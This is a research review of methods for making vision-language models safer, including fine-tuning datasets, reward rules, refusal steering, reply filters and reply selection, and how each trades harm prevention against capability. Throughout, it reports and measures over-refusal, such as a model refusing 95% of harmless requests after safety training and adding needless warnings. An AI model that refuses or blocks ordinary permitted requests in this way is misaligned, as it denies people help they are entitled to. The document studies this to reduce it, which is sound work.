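Safety training can increase over-refusal. Of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21% before safety training, 95% after training on VLGuard, and 64% after Think-in-Safety. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, but took them from *SafeGRPO*, in which Rong, Huang and colleagues trained both versions as comparisons for their own method.

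| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused (%) | Average safety score against attacks (out of 100) | Average on five general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 89.3 | 78.0 |
| VLGuard | 95.0 | 97.0 | 16.9 |
| Think-in-Safety | 64.0 | 97.7 | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 20.0 | 99.0 | 78.8 |

After training on VLGuard, the model's accuracy on ScienceQA, a general test made up of multiple-choice questions, fell from 91.9% to 5.6%. That is well below what guessing would achieve, so lost knowledge can't be the only cause. Rong and colleagues say that the trained model stopped giving answers in the required format. It may also have refused many of the questions.

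Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking normally reasons at length before it answers, so three rounds of full training on VLGuard's short replies, which contain no reasoning, could easily disrupt how it answers. VLGuard was designed for an earlier kind of model, and LLaVA-1.5 refused only 4.5% of VLGuard's own harmless questions after training on it. The 95% is therefore good evidence that this data can badly damage a modern reasoning model, but a poor estimate of VLGuard's effect on models in general. A replication by another team, with settings chosen for VLGuard, would show how much of the damage comes from the data itself.

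### Explaining the danger in the training replies

Ding and colleagues thought the stock refusals, rather than the harmful requests, caused most of the damage. They kept VLGuard's 2,000 harmful examples but had a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, write new replies that explain why each request is unsafe before giving a safe response. They tested the result on MSSBench, which pairs the same request with images of safe and dangerous situations.

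| Model and training | MMMU accuracy (%) | Right response, safe situation (%) | Right response, dangerous situation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 51.0 | 99.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, stock refusals | 41.6 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, explained replies | 44.7 | 91.2 | 23.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, none | 54.3 | 99.7 | 3.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, stock refusals | 52.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, explained replies | 52.9 | 88.3 | 35.4 |

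Training on the explained replies restored much of the models' helpfulness in safe situations. It also made them miss more dangers, which shows that part of the earlier safety came from refusing indiscriminately. A model that refused about 60% of requests at random would get about 60% of the dangerous situations right and 40% of the safe ones. The models trained on stock refusals got more than 40% of the safe situations right, so they had learned to distinguish danger from safety to some extent, but less well than their scores on dangerous situations suggest.

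VLGuard's harmful examples are mostly obvious, so a model can learn only a limited amount from them about harm that arises from a combination of inputs, even with good explanations. Ding and colleagues therefore built MIS, a dataset in which each request comes with two images. In one test example, a camera and a bedroom are harmless separately, but a request that combines them can amount to secret surveillance. The training set has about 4,000 two-image examples, with replies that describe the images, reason about the intent and then respond safely. The team added only 500 ordinary questions.

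Training InternVL2.5-8B on this set raised its average accuracy on five general tests by 0.83% and greatly reduced attack success on several safety tests. The accuracy gain may be partly because a model ten times larger, from the same family, wrote the replies. The smaller model could have learned better description and reasoning from them, as well as safer behaviour. A useful comparison would be training on the larger model's answers to ordinary questions, written in the same style but without any safety content.

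*Think in Safety* (2025) tested 11 multimodal reasoning models and found that many had become easier to attack, although long reasoning sometimes helped them notice hidden risks. Its training set, Think-in-Safety, therefore contains written reasoning about safety, and training on it improved both resistance to attacks and awareness of risks. But in Rong and colleagues' tests, this training raised over-refusal to 64% and lowered the average score on general tests by 26 points, so including reasoning in the training replies is not enough to protect capability. Imitating someone else's reasoning may displace the way a reasoning model already works. InternVL2.5-8B would have had this problem to a lesser degree.

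### Rewards computed from rules

SafeGRPO lets the model write its own reasoning and rewards it for reaching the right conclusion. It uses GRPO and a training set of about 3,000 image-text pairs. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-5 had labelled the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe. The model must produce these three labels as it reasons, then answer or refuse. The reward is

format · (0.5 · label score + 0.5 · behaviour score)

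The format term is 1 if the reply has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The label score is 0 if the model labels the combination incorrectly. Otherwise it is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels the model gets right. The behaviour score is 1 only if the model labels the combination correctly and answers or refuses as it should.

Take again the photograph of the bathroom shelf, with the question of what to move out of a toddler's reach. The image, the text and the combination are all safe:

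| What the model does | Label score | Behaviour score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets all three labels right and answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls only the image unsafe, and answers | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Gets all three labels right but refuses | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Calls the combination unsafe and refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This method should protect capability in two ways. It penalises a wrongful refusal exactly as much as the matching harmful answer, so the model gains nothing by refusing everything. It also trains the model on its own replies, so the model doesn't have to copy an unfamiliar style. In Rong and colleagues' tests, the average safety score against attacks rose from 89.3 to 99.0, while over-refusal and general ability hardly changed.

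However, the rule measures helpfulness only crudely. Software classifies a reply as a refusal if it contains words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe". Taken literally, this would count a good answer about bleach as a refusal if it warned that mixing bleach with other cleaners is unsafe. Any reply without these words counts as an answer, however poor. Rong and colleagues also dropped every example that GPT-5 gave a mid-range safety score, so the training data contained few borderline cases.

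A harder test suggests that these gains do not carry over to ordinary conversations. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong et al., 2026) contains 195 conversations in which a legitimate task becomes risky because of an earlier event. In one, the user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to slice tomatoes on it. A model passes on safety only if it deals with the risk, so a stock refusal fails. The table shows the percentage of conversations that each version of Qwen3-VL-8B handled safely and, after the slash, helpfully.

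| Training | Instruct version (%) | Thinking version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 / 3.9 | 6.2 / 8.4 |
| VLGuard | 1.9 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 0.3 |
| MIS | 1.2 / 2.1 | 1.9 / 2.2 |
| Think-in-Safety | 7.9 / 6.2 | 7.7 / 6.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 4.3 / 5.0 | 5.1 / 6.7 |

None of these methods got the model above 8% on safety. SafeGRPO made the Thinking version slightly worse and improved the Instruct version by about three conversations out of 195. Three of SafeGRPO's developers also worked on DailySafe, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the result.

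The starting models did so badly that the test may be weak evidence of how the training would affect stronger ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both handled more than 92% of the conversations safely, although Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge. Replacing the pictures with written descriptions left both Qwen3-VL-8B versions below 10%, so poor vision is not their only problem. A small model may lack the knowledge or memory that the task requires, which safety training cannot supply.

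### Helping the model recognise the request

Another approach assumes that a model can already refuse but fails to detect when it should. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of four open models on 972 requests, each given once as text and once with an image. The models' refusal rate on harmful requests was about 32 percentage points lower when an image carried part of the content. The internal states for harmful text requests lay on the side of a boundary where the models usually refuse, while most of those for the image versions lay on the other side.

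When the researchers then moved the states of multimodal inputs across this boundary, the models began to refuse even harmless requests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the refusal mechanism learned from text still works when an image is present. CMRM, which subtracts the effect of a blank image, is based on a similar idea but adjusts the states during each reply. MMAligner instead changes the weights, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

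Its training sets a firm lower limit, which requires the state for each harmful input to move past the boundary, and a softer upper limit, which discourages moving it much further. To preserve capability, it also keeps the states for harmless inputs where they were. Across the four models, the average refusal rate for harmful multimodal requests rose to 99%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by less than 2%.

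However, refusal is the only safe response this boundary can trigger. Moving the state towards refusal doesn't teach the model to write the warning that the user with the two cleaning products needs. The loss of less than 2% is for harmless inputs in general, so it doesn't show how the model treats harmless requests that look risky. Those requests lie closest to the boundary and are the easiest to move across it by mistake.

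Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, try to teach fuller responses by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The copy, called the teacher, receives a note about what the user probably intends. The student sees only the image and the request. It writes a reply, and at every token the teacher calculates which next tokens it would have preferred. Training minimises

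average over tokens of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

where KL is the same measure of distance that the KL penalty uses. In the cleaning example, the note might record that the two products are visible, that the request may mean using them in one mixture, and that the user may only want to clean a bathroom. As the student begins to state quantities, the teacher gives more probability to a warning, and the student learns to do so without the note. The method should preserve capability because the teacher is the original model, so its preferences differ from the student's mainly where the note matters. One example in five also comes from ordinary data with standard replies.

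The results depend heavily on the quality of the notes. Giving Qwen3-VL-4B notes from another dataset, some of which contained unsupported guesses about bad motives, raised the share of replies that opened with a refusal from 12.9% to 45.0% and lowered the share that were both safe and helpful from 25.0% to 11.7%. With new notes limited to what the image and text supported, 41.7% of replies were both safe and helpful, and 12.1% opened with a refusal. Notes taken from unrelated requests gave only 23.3% safe and helpful replies, so the model was using the content of the notes. All four safe-and-helpful rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that they come from only 60 of the 300 test inputs and are therefore rather uncertain.

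After training on 1,447 examples with the new notes, the student gave replies that were both safe and helpful 53.5% of the time on two tests of harmful combinations, up from 43.9%. This is one of the few results here in which a single measure requires both, though nearly half of the replies still failed it. Training took 8 hours, compared with 41 for a method based on GRPO.

### Refusing to point as well as to explain

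The effect of safety training can depend on the form of answer requested as well as the wording of the question. Many multimodal models can locate an object in an image by returning the coordinates of a point or box, which a robot or another program may then act on. Shayegani and colleagues made 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differ only in whether they ask for a written answer or a location. On average, five models refused the requests for a location 31 to 59 percentage points less often, depending on the type of harm. On one set, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of requests for a written answer and 9.7% of requests for a location.

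To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on fewer than 300 refusals, mostly refusals to give a location. They added at least 1,400 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, paired with the model's own correct answers, and 1,548 ordinary examples of locating objects. Refusal of harmful location requests on the same set rose to 96.5%. For a type of harm absent from training, refusal rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. Accuracy in locating ordinary objects stayed at about 65%.

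Over-refusal on MOSSBench rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. It stayed at or below 5.3% on harmless requests similar to those in training, so the model became more cautious mainly on requests unlike its training examples. Shayegani and colleagues call the increase modest next to the 95% and 64% reported in *SafeGRPO*. That comparison is weak because the starting models refused different shares of MOSSBench and the two teams used different judges. The increase still means that the model refuses about one more harmless request in eleven.

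The team also trained versions of the model with parts of the data removed. The version trained without examples of refusing to give a location refused at most 3% of harmful location requests, even though it refused more requests for written answers on two of the three test sets. The version trained without any safety examples in written form, harmful or harmless, refused 55.0% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. Harmless examples seem to prevent unnecessary refusals only for the kind of request they resemble, as Xue and colleagues found for text.

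### Rewarding the best reply that policy allows

Most of these methods still train the model either to answer or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. A request may have both harmless and harmful uses, and its wording often doesn't show which the user intends. In safe-completion training, OpenAI therefore judges the reply instead of the user's intent, and teaches the model to give the most helpful reply that the company's safety policy permits.

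In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning gives each reply a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

reward = h · s

A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and suggesting something useful. Illustrative scores for three replies to a risky question show the effect:

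| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Answer without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A seriously unsafe reply has a safety score of zero, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little reward, so training favours better safe replies. But the product does not set a strict limit on unsafe replies. If the full answer were only a minor violation, with a safety score of 0.7, its reward would be 0.70, which is higher than the safer answer's.

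When the reward is the product of helpfulness and safety scores, whether an unsafe reply can win depends on the best fully safe alternative. Since helpfulness cannot exceed 1, an unsafe reply can never earn more than its safety score, so it loses whenever that score is below the helpfulness of the best fully safe reply. For example, a fully helpful reply with a safety score of 0.3 loses to a fully safe reply with a helpfulness of 0.6 but beats one with a helpfulness of 0.2. Giving credit for well-explained refusals reduces this risk, because it raises the reward for the safe alternative when the model should not answer.

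Yuan and colleagues compared two models with a set-up similar to o4-mini's, one trained to refuse and one trained on safe completions. The safe-completion model was more helpful, safer on requests that could have harmless or harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly malicious ones. Its remaining mistakes were also less severe. A comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier o3 showed a similar pattern, but those models differ in many other ways.

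The test set contained about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. Yuan and colleagues describe them by topic and do not mention images, so the results are not evidence about image-based harm. The scoring method can also be used for prompts with images, provided that the models scoring the replies receive the image. Without it, they might give the highest score to a reply that states how much of each cleaning product to use.

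### Who chooses the balance, and when

All of these methods strike some balance between harm and over-refusal, but the choice is often indirect:

| Method | What sets the balance | When |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, MIS, Think-in-Safety, location refusals | The mix of examples and the style of the replies | When the team builds the dataset |
| DPO on SPA-VL | GPT-4V's choice between two replies | During labelling |
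| Unlearning | The weight γ on ordinary examples | Before training |
| SafeGRPO | Equal penalties for both errors, and the mix of prompts | Before training |
| MMAligner | The refusal boundary the model learned from text | Mostly during its earlier safety training |
| Self-distillation | The original model's judgement, given the notes | During its earlier training and the writing of the notes |
| Safe completions | The company's policy and the product of two scores | When the company writes the policy and the scoring rules |
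| Explicit budget | A stated limit on average harm, over-refusal or both | Before training, with the multiplier adjusting during it |

Without an explicit budget, the developer chooses the training setup and learns the result afterwards, rather than specifying a result and having training search for the weight on harm that achieves it. The result can be sensitive to the setup. When Shayegani and colleagues changed which harmless and harmful examples they included, refusals on MOSSBench went from 24.7% to 55.0%, and neither figure could have been predicted from the training objective.

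Most of the indirect methods have an advantage over a budget because they don't need a scorer whose average matches the true rate of harm. SafeGRPO needs correct labels, and safe-completion training needs scores that rank the better reply higher. Han's experiments showed that a budget enforces the wrong limit when its scorer is badly calibrated.

Fixed penalties also build in an assumption about how many users mean harm. SafeGRPO treats a wrongful refusal and a harmful answer as equally bad on each prompt. If half of its training prompts were harmful, the model would learn to behave as though half of its users meant harm. The real share is probably far smaller, and a developer might consider one very dangerous answer worse than hundreds of wrongful refusals. Separate budgets for harm and over-refusal let the developer express both judgements as numbers, although training enforces the budgets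 only on the training prompts.

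## Filters, steering and instructions that leave the weights unchanged

Fine-tuning needs data, computation and access to a model's weights, and it can damage skills the model already has. To avoid this, a developer can leave the weights unchanged and control the model while it runs. The developer can filter out bad replies, steer the model by altering its internal states, use a scoring rule to pick the best of several replies, or instruct the model to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is worth doing only if it strikes a better balance between preventing harm and avoiding over-refusal than these measures do.

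### Filters that ask for another reply

A filter that reads only the prompt has to accept or reject the request outright. Beaver-Guard-V, which Ji and colleagues trained on BeaverTails-V, reads the prompt and the finished reply together. If it classifies the pair as unsafe, the system discards the reply and the model writes another.

Ji and colleagues trained one version on only safe and unsafe labels, and another that also learned severity grades (minor, moderate and severe). They compared both with Llama Guard 3 Vision. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the measured error rates to 10,000 requests, 1% of which produce a harmful reply.

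| Filter | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful replies caught, of 100 | Safe replies flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 84 | 7,029 |
| Beaver-Guard-V, two labels | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 93 | 4,653 |
| Beaver-Guard-V, severity grades | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 87 | 1,980 |

Even with the best filter, only about one flag in 24 would be correct. The false-positive rate was measured on BeaverTails-V, where most prompts concern harmful subjects, so a filter would probably flag ordinary holiday photographs much less often. The measured rate may be more accurate for users who ask legitimate questions about medicines or weapons.

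Ji and colleagues trained and tested Beaver-Guard-V on the same dataset, BeaverTails-V, which gives it an advantage in the comparison with Llama Guard 3 Vision. The dataset also treats as harmful some subjects that a general filter might reasonably allow, such as psychological horror and infidelity. But Beaver-Guard-V was also more accurate on SPA-VL (0.88 against 0.64) and on the three parts of MM-SafetyBench (0.85 to 0.90 against 0.65 to 0.70). Llama Guard 3 Vision dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to the filters available in 2026.

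A later check by Han gives a rough idea of how well newer general models could do the job. One person looked at the images and labelled 200 replies, mostly to adversarial prompts. Qwen3.8-Max, which was given only the text, found 72% of the replies that the person considered harmful, and 81% of its "harmful" labels matched the person's. For Qwen3-VL-Plus, which was also given the images, only 54% matched, so access to the image does not guarantee fewer false alarms.

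Ji and colleagues found that five rounds of filtering and rewriting with Beaver-Guard-V improved safety by 40.9% on average across the models they tested. They do not say whether this is a relative or a percentage-point change, and they report no over-refusal rate for the filtered models.

How much rewriting helps depends on how likely the model's next draft is to be harmful. Suppose the filter's errors are independent from one draft to the next. If half of a model's replies to a request are harmful, 14% of the replies that pass the filter will be harmful. If the model answers harmfully every time, a harmful reply gets through 13% of the time on the first draft and 50% of the time within five, because the filter can miss on each new draft. In practice, a filter will often make the same decision about similar drafts, so the increase would be smaller. For a harmless request, rewriting mostly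 adds delay, since the filter would reject five safe drafts in a row only 0.03% of the time. That figure would be higher if something in the image or question triggered the filter every time.

A model can also check its own replies. ECSO (Gou et al., 2024) prompts the model to judge whether its reply is safe and to write a new one if not. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini tested ECSO on five open models asked to describe unsafe images. Refusals rose from 0.2% to 37.0% for Molmo2, but by less than 5 percentage points for the other four. The model does not see the image during the check, so it can miss harm that only the image reveals. A model that failed to recognise a harmful request may also fail to recognise its own harmful answer.

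### Steering towards refusal

Steering changes the model's internal states while it processes a request. The aim is to make the refusal that the backbone learned from text work for images too. The developer first collects harmful text requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, then records the state at the last token of each. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

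d = average state for refused requests − average state for answered requests

After scaling d to length 1, the simplest form of steering computes

new state = h + α · (h · d) · d

Here h is the current state, h · d measures how far it points towards refusal, and α sets the strength of the steering. Steering pushes a state further towards refusal if it already points that way, and towards answering if it points away.

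*VLM-GUARD* (2025) applied this idea to LLaVA-1.5-7B, using directions from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless text questions. It steers only when the state points towards harm. The attack success rate fell from 34% to 6% on harmful questions with a blank image, and from 72% to 6% on a set of 100 requests that need both the image and the text. The paper explains the method inconsistently, as one formula removes the refusal direction from the state and a later one strengthens it. Only the second should increase refusal.

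To check quality, the same paper measured the replies' perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to another language model. It rose slightly on the 100 image-and-text requests, from 12.3 to 13.1. But perplexity would not reveal over-refusal or a loss of skill, because a stock refusal to a harmless question is fluent, predictable text.

D'Incà and colleagues found that simple steering can make a model refuse harmless images. At one layer of Gemma3, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of safe pictures. This happens because an image often shifts the model's internal state along the refusal direction, whatever the image shows. Their method, MARS, therefore subtracts the average state produced by randomly coloured images, much like the blank-image correction described earlier, which subtracts the shift caused by an image.

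Suppose coloured images have an average value of 4 along the refusal direction, a violent picture has 5 and a holiday photograph has 3.5. Both pictures have positive values, so simple steering would push both towards refusal. Subtracting the average gives the violent picture a value of +1 and the photograph −0.5. MARS steers only inputs with positive values, so it does not steer the photograph.

MARS moves the state by the distance to the nearer of the two text averages, so the size of the move does not depend on how far above zero the value is. A harmless picture with a value of +0.01 can be pushed as hard as a clearly harmful one, which could explain some of the remaining over-refusal. The method acts at a single layer, chosen using only text data, and stops once the model has generated the first token of its reply.

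The table shows how often each model refused to describe unsafe and safe pictures, and its accuracy on MMMU, before and after steering with MARS.

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused (%) | Safe pictures refused (%) | MMMU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
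| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Subtracting the image component made a large difference. Without this subtraction, steering made Molmo2 refuse 99.2% of safe pictures and InternVL3.5 refuse 63.9%. The correction needs few images, since eight coloured ones worked almost as well as 128.

Accuracy on MMMU hardly changed for four models, probably because MARS left most of the questions unsteered. But Qwen3.5's accuracy fell by 12.6 points. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal, but the steered model refused only 0.6% of safe pictures. Exam questions may trigger refusal much more often than ordinary pictures, or steering may have harmed the model's reasoning. Counting the refusals among Qwen3.5's MMMU answers would distinguish these explanations.

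The safety gains are also hard to judge, because describing an unsafe picture is not always harmful. A content moderator or a blind user may need an accurate description of a violent scene. HADES provides better evidence of a safety benefit, because the user asks how to carry out the harmful activity in the image. MARS raised refusal rates on it from 17–65% to 59–99.5%. None of the tests used harmless requests that look risky, where over-refusal is most likely.

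Steering depends on what the backbone has already learned about refusing harmful requests, though it seems to work even when the backbone has learned little. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text requests used to find its steering direction. Steering along that direction still raised refusals by 32 points on HADES and 28 points on the unsafe pictures.

### Choosing among several replies

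The constrained problem behind Safe RLHF can also be applied without training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, introduced a method called LARA that uses a multiplier to rank replies from an unchanged model. They built and tested it for text-only models. It needs a reward model and a cost model, as Safe RLHF does, and it works as follows:

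1. The model writes several replies to each prompt in a small calibration set, and the two scoring models score them.
2. For a trial value of λ, each reply gets a weight of e^((R − λ · C)/β), where R is its reward and C its cost. The weighted replies imitate the best policy for that λ.
3. The weighted average cost falls as λ rises, so a simple search finds the λ at which it equals the safety budget.
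4. For each new request, the model writes N replies, and the system delivers the one with the highest R − λ · C.

A developer who wants a different budget can repeat the search on the stored scores in place of another training run.

Chittepu and colleagues describe the multiplier as the exact solution of the constrained problem for methods that choose among complete replies. But choosing the single best reply only approximates that solution, as the earlier risky-question example shows. The starting model gives full and guarded answers equally often, and calibration sets λ to 0.359, which should make a third of the answers full. At this λ, however, the guarded answer scores higher (0.78 against 0.64), so it is chosen whenever it appears among the drafts. With four drafts, the user gets a full answer only about 6% of the time. If λ is below 0.267, this rises to 94%.

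Real replies vary much more than this, which smooths out the jump. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, the average cost exceeded the budget when the multiplier was below its calibrated value and stayed within the budget when it was above, as intended.

When separate reward and cost models scored 1,024 replies, LARA had the best balance between reward and cost among the methods that left the weights unchanged. Safe RLHF, which fine-tuned the model, did better. GPT-4o-mini also rated Safe RLHF higher, but its helpfulness and harmlessness scores for the Llama model's replies were similar at λ values of 0, 0.6 (the calibrated value) and 2.0.

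Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini mixes up the two qualities, because its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but the scoring models used as judges came from the Safe RLHF project and may share errors with the ones that chose the replies. Human ratings of replies chosen at different multipliers would show whether LARA makes a difference that people notice.

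Applying LARA to a multimodal model would require scoring models that can process images. Every request would also need more computation, because the model has to write N replies and both scorers have to score each one. LARA can only choose among the replies the model writes, so if none of them warns a user against mixing two cleaning products, no multiplier can select a reply that does.

### A plain safety instruction

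An instruction to decline harmful requests takes almost no effort to try. Han gave one to the untrained Qwen3-VL-2B and compared it with the same model after training with calibrated budgets.

| Qwen3-VL-2B | Harm, 1,037 prompts (%) | Harm, HADES (%) | Refusals of harmless MOSSBench prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or training | 17.1 | 48.4 | 3 |
| Safety instruction | 5.0 | 12.4 | 25 |
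| Calibrated training | 4.8 | 12.8 | 4 |

The instruction reduced harm as much as training did, so the two differ in over-refusal, which a harm rate alone would not show. With the instruction, the model refused 29 of the 400 harmless prompts (about 7%). MOSSBench accounts for 25 of these refusals, so over-refusal almost entirely affects people whose legitimate questions look risky.

Suppose one risky-looking request in a hundred is really harmful. The break-even formula used earlier for blank images then gives about 180 wrongful refusals for each harmful reply prevented with the instruction, and about 8 with training. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on one extra refusal in a hundred prompts.

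Han tested one instruction on one small model, and a better-worded instruction or a larger model might do better. Results also depend on the attack. *VLM-GUARD* tested two published instructions on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On requests that need both image and text, the instructions cut attack success from 72% to 10% and 13%. On harmful questions with a blank image, they cut it only from 34% to 32% and 24%.

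### When to replace fine-tuning and when to add to it

The choice of method often depends on access to the model. A company that uses a hosted model can usually write an instruction and add a filter, but it cannot steer the model's internal states. LARA needs no access to the weights, but someone has to train or obtain suitable scoring models.

These methods can replace fine-tuning when wrongful refusals do little damage. A tool that sorts product photographs rarely gets legitimate questions about poisons, so a strict instruction may be enough. The methods also suit temporary needs, such as protecting users from a newly discovered attack while developers prepare a training run. For a general assistant, the direct comparisons favour training. Calibrated training refused far fewer harmless requests than the instruction at the same harm rate, and Safe RLHF struck a better balance than LARA.

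Fine-tuning is also better when the right response is one the model rarely writes, because filters, steering and LARA cannot teach it a new kind of reply.

A filter works well alongside training, because a trained model is more likely to write a safe reply when asked for another draft. But the filter's false alarms become harder to justify as the model improves. If training leaves only 5 harmful replies in 10,000, Beaver-Guard-V would catch about 4 of them and flag about 2,000 safe ones at its measured error rates. A developer could reduce these false alarms by acting only on replies that the filter grades as severe and leaving milder cases to the trained model.

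## How to tell whether capability was preserved

To compare training with filters, steering or instructions, evaluators need to know how much each one reduces capability as well as how much harm it prevents. To show that safety training caused no loss, they need to measure three things: how often the model gives harmful help on kinds of input that its training did not cover, how often it refuses harmless requests that look risky, and how accurately it answers general questions about images. If they omit one, they can miss a failure such as the over-refusal that a plain safety instruction caused in Qwen3-VL-2B.

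### How far the test prompts differ from the training data

Shayegani and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests for locations in an image, then tested them on three sets increasingly different from the training data. The trained Qwen3-VL-8B refused 96.5% of harmful location requests in the first set, which came from the same dataset as some of the training prompts. It refused 92.8% in the second, a different dataset about a familiar kind of harm, social bias. It refused 68.9% in the third, which covered accidents involving robots, a topic not included in training. Within the third set, it refused 97.2% of requests that endangered a person, but only 59.0% of those that endangered the robot and 64.0% of those that endangered property, a weakness that testing on the first set alone would have missed.

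Harmless test prompts also need to differ from the training data. Han reported that after calibrated training, the model refused 4% of the MOSSBench test prompts, but the 200 harmless prompts he used for training also came from MOSSBench. The refusal rate could be higher on harmless prompts from another source that look risky.

Han's second over-refusal test used the safe half of MSSBench. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes the full set as 1,820 image-text pairs, half safe and half unsafe, scored by accuracy. A model that answered everything and one that refused everything would both score 50%, so researchers need to report accuracy on each half separately.

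### How MOSSBench makes harmless requests look risky

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MOSSBench*, collected 300 harmless requests with images, 100 of each of three kinds:

| Kind | Why a model might refuse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated risk | Something in the image looks dangerous but does not matter to the request | A route map that happens to show a gun shop |
| Negated harm | The image shows harm in order to oppose it | A poster with a prohibition sign over a scene of domestic violence |
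| Counterintuitive interpretation | The request has an obvious harmless meaning and a far-fetched harmful one | A girl holding a parrot, with the question of whether it is safe to "put it in a cage" |

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the scenarios. The team found or generated pictures for them, removed unnatural or harmful cases by hand, and had five crowd workers rate each remaining request. The average harm rating was 1.84 on a scale from 1 to 5, but for 9% of the requests, most of the workers thought an AI system could not answer without giving harmful content. If these requests stayed in the final set of 300, about 27 are disputed, so a refusal rate of a few percent may not be a fault.

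MOSSBench counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if the answer is wrong. It counts a reply that gives only general guidance or alternatives as a refusal. It therefore measures whether a model attempts to answer, and measuring the quality of the answer requires a separate test.

Poor vision can also cause over-refusal. Li and colleagues examined 30 requests that Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro had refused, and found errors in about 35% of the models' descriptions of the images, such as mistaking a toy gun for a real one. In cases of exaggerated risk, the models often stopped refusing when given a correct description. In the other two kinds of case, they mostly kept refusing even when told what the image showed and what the user meant. Training that damages a model's vision could therefore increase over-refusal without making the model more cautious.

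### What MMBench and MMMU test and miss

To measure general accuracy, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) assembled *MMBench*, a set of 3,217 multiple-choice questions on 20 abilities, from locating objects to recognising social relations. They ask each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time on a single attempt but 0.4% under this rule. The rule lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 11 points, to 62.5%.

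*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is a harder test, with about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, 900 of them in the validation set. The questions require perception, subject knowledge and reasoning. In a sample of 150 errors by GPT-4V, 35% came from misreading the image, 29% from missing knowledge and 26% from faulty reasoning. A lower score after safety training is not enough to tell which of these abilities got worse.

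Both tests consist mainly or entirely of multiple-choice questions, so a model could get worse at explanations and long conversations, or start adding needless warnings, and still keep its score.

Benchmarks can also fail to reveal a loss of vision, because models can answer many questions without the image. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, according to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). Suppose a model scores 70% with images and 52% without. Losing its vision completely would lower its score by 18 points, but losing a tenth of the benefit it gets from images would lower it by less than 2 points, which is hard to detect.

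*MMMU-Pro* (2024) tries to correct this by removing questions that text-only models can answer and adding more answer options. In one version, the question itself appears inside the image. But when *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four newer models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1) without the images on six sets of questions, including MMMU-Pro, they kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average.

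MMBench seems harder to answer without images, since a text-only version of GPT-4 scored 2.9%. However, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to help find and remove questions that models could answer from text, so newer models may score higher without images. A developer can account for this by running a test with and without images, before and after safety training. If the gap between the two scores narrows, the model is making less use of the images.

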